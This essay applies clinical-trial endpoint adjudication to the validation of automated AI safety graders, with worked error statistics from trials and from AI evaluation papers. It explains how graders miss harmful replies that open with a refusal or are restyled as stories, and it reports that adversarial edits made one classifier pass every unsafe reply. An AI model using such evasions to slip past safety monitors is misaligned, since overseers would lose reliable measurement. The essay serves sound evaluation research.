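# Auditing automated AI safety graders with methods from clinical endpoint adjudication

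## How trials classify events and how AI evaluations classify outputs

An AI safety evaluation measures how often an AI system produces harmful output. Evaluators send the system prompts, often written to provoke bad behaviour, and count the replies that break a stated rule. Reading thousands of replies takes more people than most teams have, so many evaluators use an automated safety grader ("grader"), a language model or trained classifier that labels each reply as safe or unsafe. They calculate the published failure rate from those labels, so it includes the grader's mistakes.

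An "event" here is whatever a study counts, such as a heart attack in a heart drug trial or an unsafe output in an AI evaluation. Clinical trials, like AI evaluations, require a decision about whether each possible event qualifies. The site investigator, the doctor at a trial hospital who first reports a possible event, makes the initial classification. Many trials then pass the case to an adjudication committee of independent experts who usually do not know which treatment the patient received. *Endpoint adjudication in cardiovascular clinical trials* (Khan, Usman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as expert review of the events that investigators identify, after which only those that meet the trial's definition enter the analysis.

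### From a hospital bed to the analysed count

In the 1990s, the PURSUIT trial tested eptifibatide, a drug that stops blood platelets from clumping, in patients with acute coronary syndromes (sudden episodes of poor blood flow to the heart). It enrolled 10,948 patients at 726 hospitals in 27 countries. The main outcome was death or a new heart attack within 30 days. *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial* (Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues, 2001) describes the trial's process for deciding which patients had had a new heart attack.

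In an invented example, a patient joins the trial with chest pain and has bypass surgery two days later. Blood tests after the operation show a heart-muscle enzyme at six times the upper limit of normal. Under the protocol, any level above five times that limit after bypass surgery counts as a heart attack. But the patient feels well, and the investigator, who sees such rises after many operations, reports no new heart attack on the trial's data form.

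In some trials, the committee reviewed only the events that investigators reported, so it would not have seen this patient. PURSUIT's staff instead ran a computer search of the whole database for every patient with raised enzymes, a suspicious electrocardiogram, recurrent poor blood flow to the heart, an urgent procedure to reopen an artery, or an investigator's report of a heart attack. The search finds our patient because of the enzyme value. Staff at the Duke Clinical Research Institute then assemble a folder with the data forms, discharge summary, enzyme results, electrocardiograms and a summary worksheet, translating records into English where necessary. Two physicians who don't know which treatment the patient received read the folder separately. They agree that the enzyme rule applies, so the main analysis counts the patient as having had a heart attack, whatever the investigator wrote.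 If they had disagreed, a group of senior cardiologists would have decided the case. As a check, the senior group also re-read 10% of the cases on which the two physicians had agreed, and found no inconsistencies.

The computer search flagged 5,005 patients, 46% of everyone in the trial, and the committee confirmed a heart attack in 1,415 of them. Investigators had reported 766 heart attacks. The committee confirmed 599 of those and rejected the other 167. It also found 816 that investigators had not reported.

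The drug's apparent benefit depended on who classified the events. The investigators recorded a death or heart attack in 8.1% of patients on the main dose of eptifibatide and 10.0% of those on placebo (P = 0.0007). The committee recorded one in 14.2% and 15.7% (P = 0.042), which cut the relative reduction from 19% to just under 10%. The committee's rates for heart attacks alone differed by one percentage point, which chance could plausibly explain (P = 0.137).

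### From a prompt to a published failure rate

In a hypothetical AI evaluation with 1,000 prompts, one prompt is presented as a scene for a novel and requests an email that would trick hospital staff into giving up their passwords. The chatbot begins with two sentences of refusal, then offers an "illustration" that is a complete and usable email.

A script stores the prompt and the reply, then inserts both into a grading template with a rubric, the written instructions that define an unsafe output. The grader returns either a label or a score that the script converts into a label using a cut-off. In this case it returns "safe", and the script adds that label to the tally. The final tally is 125 unsafe outputs, and the evaluators publish a failure rate of 12.5%. If the prompts were deliberate attacks, the evaluators would probably call the same number an attack success rate, the share of attacks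 that are followed by an output judged unsafe.

Nobody looks at that email again unless someone reads a sample of the transcripts. This pipeline has no equivalent of PURSUIT's enzyme search, which sent cases to a second reader even when the first had seen nothing wrong. The published 12.5% corresponds to the investigators' count in PURSUIT before committee review.

| Role | Clinical trial | AI evaluation |
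|---|---|---|
| Makes the initial classification | Site investigator | Grader |
| Reviews it | Adjudication committee | Human auditors |
| Sets the rules | Charter | Rubric |
| Holds the evidence | Case folder | Transcript |
| Is under comparison | Treatment arm | Model under test |

The correspondence is useful but inexact in several places, most importantly in its top row, because a trial has many investigators and an evaluation applies one grader to every model. A doctor who misunderstands the enzyme rule misclassifies patients at one hospital, and random assignment tends to spread those patients over both arms. A grader that treats an opening refusal as proof of a safe answer will misclassify every reply that refuses and then complies. If one model writes such replies more often than another, the grader will overstate that model's safety by more, even though the rubric and the grader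 were the same for both. Statisticians call this differential misclassification, meaning error rates that differ between the groups under comparison. Using one grader also has a practical advantage, because evaluators can estimate its error rates from one calibration set, a collection of cases that both humans and the grader have labelled. Doing the same for the doctors at 726 hospitals would be expensive.

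The reviewers also differ in whether their decisions change the results. In PURSUIT's main analysis, the committee's verdict replaced the investigator's. Human auditors of an AI grader more often read a small share of its cases and leave its labels in the count, so they describe the grader's errors without correcting them.

In a trial, the people classifying an event may have different evidence. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, give the example of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, where the doctor on site may know the patient's symptoms and history while a central assessor has only the video of the bowel. An AI grader and its auditor normally work from the same text, so their disagreements are less likely than those in a trial to come from missing evidence, and more likely to come from the wording of the rubric.

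### Why trials took up adjudication, and what regulators expect

Early large trials in acute coronary disease counted deaths, which need little interpretation. Mahaffey and colleagues explain that adjudication committees became integral to these trials once the main outcome came to include non-fatal events such as heart attacks, heart failure and strokes. Doctors often disagree about whether a patient has had a heart attack, because symptoms, enzymes and electrocardiograms can conflict. Khan and colleagues would skip adjudication for deaths from any cause but keep it for outcomes that need judgement, such as heart attack, bleeding or unstable angina. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer gives meaningful help to a criminal also seems to need judgement, which makes it much more like diagnosing unstable angina than counting deaths.

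Events are harder to classify consistently in large trials because they have many sites. In *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials*, a report of a meeting co-sponsored by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Seltzer, Turner and colleagues (2015) write that clinicians with similar training in the same institution can legitimately disagree about an event. They expect more disagreement across countries and standards of care. Results from PURSUIT support this. In their companion paper, *Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments*, Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues (2001) sorted the 816 heart attacks that only the committee had recorded. The types differed by region, although all the investigators had received the same written definition. In North America, 46% followed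 bypass surgery, as our patient's did, compared with 3% in Eastern Europe, where the largest groups were heart attacks with clinical signs of poor blood flow and enzyme rises without symptoms.

The remaining reason is imperfect blinding. Some trials cannot hide the treatment, and some drugs have side effects that reveal it. A doctor who knows a patient is on the new drug may unintentionally judge a borderline case in the drug's favour. Participants at the FDA meeting thought a committee was worth considering in such trials even when cardiologists ran them, and recommended one wherever non-cardiologists had to report heart events.

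A committee works from a charter that fixes its definitions, evidence rules and voting procedure in advance. Seltzer and colleagues write that a charter also settles how staff will find cases, which missing documents make a case impossible to assess, and what expertise members need. A grading rubric usually covers little beyond the definitions. Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as one event. *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial* reports a review of blocked arteries in patients on a leukaemia drug, in which the reviewers treated events within 48 hours of each other as potentially one event. An AI evaluator who tries the same prompt ten times and gets three unsafe replies must likewise decide whether to count them as one event or several.

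Regulators largely let the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, decide whether to have a committee. The main international standard is the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), known as E6(R3), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree common rules. ICH adopted the current version on 16 June 2026. Under section 3.9.8, sponsors "may" set up an adjudication committee "where appropriate" to check whether the events that investigators report meet the protocol's criteria. If a sponsor does set one up, its members should typically be blind to treatment, even if nobody else in the trial is. Under section 3.9.9, any committee whose work could affect participants' safety or the reliability of the results should also have relevant expertise, manage conflicts of interest, follow written procedures such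 as a charter, and record its decisions. The US regulator, the FDA, published E6(R3) as its own final guidance in September 2025, titled *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice (GCP)* (2025).

FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes adjudication as particularly valuable when an endpoint is subjective or has a complex definition, and when the trial does not hide the treatment. It says adjudication committees are "typically masked" to the treatment. A proposed replacement, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), strengthens this to "expected to be blinded". It also bars data monitoring committees, which watch a trial's unblinded interim results, from adjudicating endpoints. The replacement was still a draft in July 2026, as the trial-services company Advarra noted in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a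 Strategic Governance Document*.

Trials still use such committees, even though Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016) found in *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* that committees and onsite assessors produced the same treatment effects on average across 47 trials. For example, the protocol in *Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention* (2026) provides for three independent cardiologists who are blind to treatment and may not discuss the cases even with the trial's principal investigator.

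### Measuring a grader's accuracy

Suppose a panel of people reads all 1,000 outputs from the invented evaluation and judges 100 of them unsafe. The panel's verdict on each output is the reference label, the standard evaluators use to judge the grader. The grader flagged 80 of the 100 unsafe outputs and 45 of the 900 safe ones.

| | Panel: unsafe | Panel: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 80 | 45 | 125 |
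| Grader: safe | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The published failure rate was 12.5%, and the panel's was 10%. The gap looks small because 20 missed events offset part of the 45 false alarms.

Several measures describe the errors themselves. The right-hand column below shows the same measures for PURSUIT's investigators, with the committee's verdict as the reference label. Patients whom the computer search did not flag are counted as having had no heart attack.

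| Measure | Definition | Invented grader | PURSUIT investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true events flagged | 80/100 = 80% | 599/1,415 = 42% |
| Specificity | Share of non-events left unflagged | 855/900 = 95% | 9,366/9,533 = 98% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are true events | 80/125 = 64% | 599/766 = 78% |
| Agreement | Share of all cases with matching verdicts | 935/1,000 = 93.5% | 9,965/10,948 = 91% |
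| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Agreement is the easiest of these measures to report and probably the most misleading. The investigators missed more than half of the heart attacks the committee recorded, yet they matched the committee on 91% of patients because most patients had no heart attack and everyone agreed about them. Similarly, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with the panel on 90% of outputs.

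Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, so the grader that never flags anything scores zero. The grader here flags 12.5% of outputs and the panel flags 10%. If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on "unsafe" for 0.125 × 0.10 = 1.25% of outputs and on "safe" for 0.875 × 0.90 = 78.75%, or 80% in total. Kappa is the observed agreement above that level, divided by the maximum possible agreement above it: (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675.

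Youden's J is also 0 for that grader, and it is 1 for a perfect grader. Trial statisticians often use the complementary error rates. Kahan and colleagues write φ for the false-positive rate (here 5%) and θ for the false-negative rate (here 20%), so J = 1 − φ − θ.

Precision depends heavily on how common events are. Suppose the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded 1,000 outputs from a safer model, only 10 of them unsafe. It would flag about 8 of the unsafe outputs along with roughly 50 safe ones, and its precision would drop from 64% to about 14%.

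Discordance, the share of cases on which two assessors disagree, needs a stated denominator. In the PURSUIT trial, the investigators and the committee disagreed about 983 patients, which was 9% of all patients in the trial and 20% of those whose folders the committee reviewed.

All these figures depend on the reference label being correct, and it may not be. Deaths over the following six months give some independent support to PURSUIT's committee: 12.6% of patients with a heart attack that only the committee had recorded died, against 3.8% of those for whom neither the committee nor the investigators had recorded one. But Mahaffey and colleagues also reviewed 540 of the committee-only cases, excluding those that followed surgery or an artery-opening procedure, and judged that in 98 of them only some clinicians would agree that a heart attack had occurred. They conceded that the trial's definition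 may have included small enzyme rises of no clinical importance. An investigator who did not report such a case may have been right, but the omission still lowered the sensitivity shown in the table above.

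## How AI evaluations check their graders today

Researchers who check an automated grader usually check it once. They have people label tens or hundreds of outputs and report how often the grader agreed with those labels. If the agreement looks good, the grader labels the rest alone.

*Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text, includes a small and fairly typical check of its grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers drew 50 replies at random from one model, and three annotators scored each reply on the grader's rubric without seeing its scores. By majority vote, the annotators counted 78% of the replies as successful attacks, while the grader counted 72%. The grader agreed with the majority vote on 94% of replies, as often as the two annotators who agreed most with each other. The researchers took this as support for using the grader.

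Those three percentages are enough to work out the grader's errors. The annotators counted 39 successes and the grader 36, and they disagreed about three replies, so the grader must have passed three replies that the annotators thought harmful. Its sensitivity was 36/39, or 92%. Its specificity was 11/11, but eleven safe replies are very few. A grader with a true specificity of 72% would still get all eleven right about 3% of the time.

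Four other papers report enough numbers for the same exercise. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for models that take spoken input, and graded the replies with a small language model that other researchers had trained on human safety judgements. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three commercial models in English and Hausa, a West African language, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used Llama Guard 3, a free safety classifier from Meta, as its grader.

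| Study | Outputs | Who labelled | Hidden from them | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Grader's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 500 | Annotators, number not given | Model, defence, grader's label | 0.81 | 98% (183/186) | 86% (271/314) | 43 false alarms, 3 misses |
| Kumar and colleagues | 200 | Two of the authors | Model, training method, all automated labels | 0.86 | 88% (99/112) | 99% (87/88) | 1 false alarm, 13 misses |
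| Said and Sani | 270 | Two safety experts | Not stated | 0.69 | 87% (167/193) | 87% (67/77) | 10 false alarms, 26 misses |
| *Scenes as an Attack Surface* | 50 | Three annotators | Grader's scores | 0.84 | 92% (36/39) | 100% (11/11) | 0 false alarms, 3 misses |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | 97 | Two raters | All but the request and reply | 0.90 | 100% | About 90% | 5 false alarms, 0 misses |

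The kappas for Kumar and colleagues and for *Scenes as an Attack Surface* are calculated from the counts. In the last row, the printed kappa of 0.90 is possible only if between 44 and 58 of the 97 items were safe, which puts the specificity between 89% and 91%.

### Opposite errors behind similar scores

Lin and colleagues' grader agreed with people on 90.8% of outputs, and the one Kumar and colleagues used agreed on 93%. Both teams accepted their grader, and the two look about equally good on agreement or kappa alone, but they tend to make opposite errors. Lin and colleagues' grader caught nearly every unsafe reply but wrongly flagged about one safe reply in seven. Kumar and colleagues' grader almost never flagged a safe reply, but it missed about one unsafe reply in nine. The same model would probably look more dangerous under the first grader than under the second.

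Lin and colleagues read through their 43 false alarms and found the same pattern in all of them. The model refused clearly, then went on to explain why the request was dangerous, or to offer prevention advice or a lawful alternative. The grader seems to have reacted to the topic. This is the reverse of the error in the hospital-password example, where a grader saw an opening refusal and missed the usable email after it. (People also disagree about how to label some of this "safe help", so not every such case has an obvious answer.)

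Lin and colleagues argued that their grader overstates risk, so their defence works at least as well as reported. Kumar and colleagues argued that their grader understates harm, which makes their improvement look smaller than it is. Both can be right, because a grader that makes errors at the same rates on two models shrinks the measured difference between them, whichever way it errs. However, neither validation table splits the errors by model or by defence, so readers cannot check whether the rates are the same. They may differ for Lin and colleagues, because a defence that pushes a model towards refusing will probably also produce more replies that refuse and then explain, which are the replies their grader gets wrong. Their conclusion about the defence would still hold, since the extra false alarms would count against it. But the failure rate they published for the defended models would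 be too high, and by more than the rate for the undefended ones.

Kumar and colleagues also ran three other graders on the same 200 replies with the same rubric. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels most often, at 93%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 91%, Llama Guard 2 at 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 82%. Sonnet is the larger and more capable of the two Claude models, so a team that picked the strongest model available would have had lower agreement with the human labels here. GPT-4o-mini had also screened the training data for these models. If it misses some kinds of bad reply, the models may have learned from examples of them before the same grader scored the models. The 13 misses would include some of these cases, but 200 replies are too few to tell.

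### What the sample and the denominator do to the score

The 88% sensitivity in Kumar and colleagues' row depends on how they chose their sample. To avoid a sample full of safe replies, they drew 100 replies that the grader had flagged and 100 that it had not. This uses labelling effort sensibly and gives good estimates of the share of unsafe replies in each group, which was 99% for flagged replies and 13% for unflagged ones. But sensitivity also depends on the relative sizes of the two groups, and few evaluations have an even split between flagged and unflagged replies.

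Suppose the same grader flags 200 of 1,000 replies. About 198 of those are truly unsafe, and so are 13%, or 104, of the 800 it does not flag. The grader has then caught 198 of 302 unsafe replies, a sensitivity of 66%. Kumar and colleagues describe their published harm rates as mild under-estimates. If their 100 unflagged replies are typical, "mild" understates the error, because in this example the grader's harm rate is 20% where people would report 30%.

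Said and Sani have a different problem, which is that they use the wrong denominator. They report a "false negative rate" of 9.6% and interpret it as the grader missing one violation in ten, but they divided the 26 misses by all 270 replies in the sample instead of by the unsafe ones alone. The paper does not give the number of unsafe replies, but its 234 matching verdicts, 10 false alarms and precision of 94.4% imply that there were 193 to 196. The false negative rate is therefore about 13%, or more than one violation in eight. The "false positive rate" of 3.7% is also a share of all replies, and dividing by only the safe ones raises it to about 13%. Lin and colleagues make the same mistake in reporting a false negative rate of 3/500. Dividing by the 186 unsafe replies gives 1.6%, which is still very low.

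Said and Sani report a kappa of 0.692 between their two experts. But the same counts, with 193 unsafe replies, also give a kappa of exactly 0.692 between the grader and the human labels. This could be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that they mislabelled the figure, in which case the paper doesn't report how well the experts agreed with each other.

Kappa depends on the share of unsafe outputs in the sample. The hypothetical grader from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, had a kappa of 0.68 when 10% of outputs were unsafe. The same grader would have a kappa of 0.75 if half were unsafe and 0.22 if 1% were. It is therefore risky to rank graders by kappas from different papers, and a team that enriches its sample with unsafe outputs will usually report a higher kappa than the grader would have in the actual evaluation.

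*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) probably shows how kappa can fall when unsafe replies are rare. One annotator, who could not see the grader's labels, reviewed 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, from a sample that deliberately over-represented unsafe outcomes. The annotator's kappa with the grader was 0.86. A model from another company also regraded 250 replies, of which the original grader had flagged only about 8%. The two graders agreed on 95.2% of them, but their kappa was 0.67. Some of the difference between the two kappas may reflect real disagreement between the models, but some must come from the lower share of unsafe replies.

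In an extreme case, a grader's agreement rate can look respectable even though it catches none of the risky outputs. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a pilot with 54 outputs on cases where a model has to work out which text in its input counts as an instruction. A language model that could see the expected behaviour graded the outputs. It matched the author's labels on 66.7% to 98.1% of outputs, depending on the type of label, but most of these figures were close to what a grader would get by always choosing the most common label. The grader matched Reynolds on none of the outputs marked as carrying a safety risk. The pilot was small and used one person's provisional labels, so it is weak evidence of how often graders fail this badly.

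### "As good as a human"

Many teams check a grader by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, did this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Three people and two graders scored 80 samples on each of twenty safety principles. For final answers, the average kappa was 0.74 between a grader and a person and 0.68 between two people. For the written reasoning, the figures were 0.71 and 0.62. The team counts this as 1,600 scored samples, although the twenty scores for the same text are not independent.

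The comparison is fair up to a point, since a grader can't be expected to match a label perfectly when people cannot agree on it. But this kind of agreement does not make a grader interchangeable with a person. When people disagree haphazardly, a majority vote removes many of their errors, and the rest tend to average out over a large sample. A grader can make the same error on every similar reply, and a larger sample does not remove it. The grader in *Scenes as an Attack Surface* was at the top of the human range, yet all of its disagreements with the majority were in the same direction.

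Low agreement between human annotators can also set an easier target for the grader. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 Bengali replies and agreed with a kappa of only 0.59. The grader, a Claude model, reached 0.67 with one annotator and 0.56 with the other. The paper notes that 0.67 exceeds its threshold of 0.65. The other score and the average of the two, 0.61, fall below it. When the annotators had to choose among four categories instead of two, their kappa fell to 0.29, which the researchers attribute to an unclear boundary between partly harmful and fully harmful replies. The rubric therefore seems a more urgent problem than the grader.

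Some evaluations check their graders thoroughly, but not the ones that produce the headline result. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) studied whether models give more harmful answers when they can look things up in documents. People checked the grader for answer accuracy on 100 examples (kappa 0.90 to 0.92) and also checked the refusal classifier (0.71 to 0.73). The harmfulness rate came from a majority vote of three safety classifiers, which the paper's main text compares only with each other (kappa 0.47 to 0.66). Their disagreements were far from random. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of replies about fraud and scams, while the other two classifiers flagged 15% and 16%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and fraud does not fit easily under any of them.

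### When the outputs change style

A grader's measured accuracy applies only to the kind of text in the calibration set. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how graders' verdicts change when a reply is rewritten in a different style with the same meaning. They took 100 replies that people had labelled, 50 unsafe and 50 safe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. A person then relabelled the rewritten replies without seeing the graders' verdicts, and agreed with the original labels 99% to 100% of the time. Any large change in a grader's verdicts must therefore have come from the style.

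The table shows the share of unsafe replies that each of four widely used open classifiers missed.

| Grader | Original text | Bulleted list | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The largest increase in missed replies was 24 percentage points, or 12 more out of 50, for the HarmBench classifier. A net change of 12 is hard to attribute to chance, although its exact size is uncertain with so few examples. LLaMA Guard 3 missed no more stories than originals, but it flagged 18% of the safe stories, compared with 12% of the safe originals. Lists made little difference to any grader's results.

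The HarmBench classifier's overall accuracy fell from 83% to 75%, much less than its sensitivity did. The classifier had become less likely to flag anything written as a story, so its misses tripled but its false alarms dropped, partly offsetting the loss in accuracy. A team that monitored only agreement would have seen a modest decline.

Differential misclassification can arise because the HarmBench classifier would miss more harmful replies from a model that tends to answer in narrative prose than from one that prefers lists. Eiras and colleagues also altered replies to try to deceive the grader. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four classifiers on the original text, then classified all 50 unsafe replies as safe.

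### An audit with near-chance results

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most alarming figures, concluding that graders perform on average only slightly better than a coin toss when they judge the results of deliberate attacks. With 6,642 human labels, it is a much larger audit than any in the table of validation studies. This result is easy to misread because of how the researchers chose the outputs.

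The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A grader called StrongREJECT scored every reply, and people labelled only the replies it flagged as harmful. They rated each reply from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They judged whether the model had gone along with the request, so instructions that would not work in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired outside labellers for the other 4,272. The outside labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz, and a review of 90 of their assignments found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful.

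People judged 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper reports these as 78% and 22%, but the percentages appear to be swapped, because 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The paper's remark that the counts fall as the harm score rises also supports this. So nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this collection were false alarms, even under a fairly inclusive definition of harm.

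The researchers then tested four other graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They cut the collection down to 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so that guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both). On requests put to the model with no attack, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% for one model and 58% for another. The choice of cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe" did not explain the low accuracy. A standard test that needs no cut-off measures how often a grader scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. For JailJudge on one model, this rate ranged from 48% to 64% across attacks, where 50% is chance. The paper also reports that combining several graders did not solve the problem.

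These results are poor, but they only measure accuracy on replies that one grader had already flagged. This excluded the plain refusals, which make up most of the output in such tests and which almost any grader gets right. If 900 of 1,000 replies were obvious refusals and the other 100 were hard cases that a grader got right half the time, it would agree with people on about 950 replies, or 95%. The same grader could therefore show high agreement in ordinary validation studies and near-chance accuracy in this audit.

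LLaMA Guard 3 may be a real example. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* it caught every unsafe item and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the safe ones. In *Know Thy Judge* it missed 4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 12% of safe ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* it was one of the four graders whose average was near chance. The samples differ in too many ways to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the selection of hard cases and how much from the attacks themselves. Definitions may also explain some of the difference, since LLaMA Guard uses its own list of hazards, while the labellers judged whether the model had complied.

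The choice of outputs also limits what the audit can show about published attack success rates. The researchers corrected these rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success had the lowest after correction. Rankings based on reported rates can therefore mislead, because false alarms inflate some attacks' rates more than others. But multiplying by precision can never raise a rate, because it removes the false alarms without adding the harmful replies that the grader missed. For the invented grader of the previous section, multiplying the published 12.5% by a precision of 64% gives 8%, which is below the panel's 10%.

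In PURSUIT, the committee counted nearly twice as many heart attacks as the investigators did, but it would have counted fewer than they did without the search for unreported ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not search the unflagged replies for misses because most were refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. A modest random sample of those replies would still have shown whether misses were rare.

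As a remedy, they suggest a benchmark limited to the 41 requests that graders judged most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is probably an artefact, since the researchers chose the requests by their accuracy in the same data. The excluded requests may also include some of the harms that evaluators most want to measure.

### What developers and evaluators disclose

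A team that borrows a grader often has to rely on the developers' published tests. Eiras and colleagues point out that these tests are uneven. The HarmBench classifier's developers tested it on 600 human-labelled samples and lightly checked its robustness. The developers of LLaMA Guard 3 tested it on examples from a standard list of hazards, but the number of examples is unknown.

Reynolds compared six related benchmarks, most of which test whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, and found that only one measured its own grader's error. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 healthcare studies that used language models as graders. Thirteen involved no human experts in checking the grader, and the rest used a median of three. Thirty-six of the 49 reported no test for bias, such as a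 preference for longer answers or for text from the grader's own model family.

That last kind of bias is especially concerning when a company grades its own models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, examines the report that Anthropic published with that model. It calls the report thorough and honest about its limits, but objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

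Said and Sani provide a little direct evidence on whether graders favour related models. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o regrade 150 replies that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded. Both graders judged 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's replies safe, but the Gemini grader judged 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. Said and Sani interpret this difference as the Gemini grader favouring a related model. That may be right, but if the 150 replies were split evenly among the three models tested, the difference is only four replies. GPT-4o's verdicts are also not human reference labels.

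This question matters for any developer's claim that a new model is no worse than the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, states that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. If that conclusion rests partly or wholly on automated graders, readers would want to know whether the graders miss problems in the new model as rarely as they did in the old one. Sensitivity measured on last year's outputs doesn't establish this, because a new model may write differently, and the story-style test shows how much a difference in style alone can change a grader's results. Lin and colleagues gave the four counts of agreement and error in one small table, and publishing the same table for each model would let readers check whether the graders' sensitivity had changed.

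## How grading errors change a reported result

A grader's misses lower the published failure rate, and its false alarms raise it. The size of each effect depends on how many outputs are truly unsafe:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The hypothetical grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If 10% of outputs are unsafe, the reported rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%, the figure its evaluators published. The first term is the share of all outputs that are unsafe and caught by the grader, and the second is the share that are safe but wrongly flagged.

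### Rare failures and false alarms

A grader produces a much less useful figure for a safer model than for a less safe one, because the safer model has fewer unsafe outputs to catch and slightly more safe ones to flag by mistake.

| True rate | Unsafe outputs caught | False alarms | Reported rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 4.95% | 5.75% | 86% |
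| 0.1% | 0.08% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 98% |

If a developer cut a model's true rate of unsafe outputs a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall by only about 60%. With 1,000 outputs per model, chance alone typically moves each reported rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so it would be hard to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% one with this evaluation. A model with no unsafe outputs would still get a reported rate of 5%, or nearly 14% with the grader that Lin and colleagues used.

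At higher failure rates the bias changes direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out where the two kinds of error cancel. Their formulas count a correct answer as the positive class, while the positive class here is the bad outcome. Their "sensitivity" is therefore specificity here, and their "specificity" is sensitivity. Youden's J is the same in both conventions because it adds the two. With unsafe outputs as the positive class, the errors cancel when

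true rate = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

For the invented grader, the errors cancel at a failure rate of 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%. The grader overstates any failure rate below 20% and understates any rate above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. In the convention used here, its specificity is 90% and its sensitivity is 70%, so its errors cancel at a failure rate of 25%.

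False alarms also build up when an attacker gets several tries. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of the replies to a request. Suppose every reply is safe and the grader wrongly flags 5% of them at random. After ten tries it will have flagged at least one reply for 40% of requests, and after fifty tries for 92%. Real false alarms tend to cluster on particular requests, so the true figures are probably lower, but they still rise with the number of tries. This seems to be part of why Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, dropped from first place to last after correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

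### Equal errors shrink a difference

Most readers of a safety evaluation want to know which of two models is safer. The first formula can be rewritten as

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the first term cancels when one reported rate is subtracted from the other. What remains is

reported difference = J × true difference

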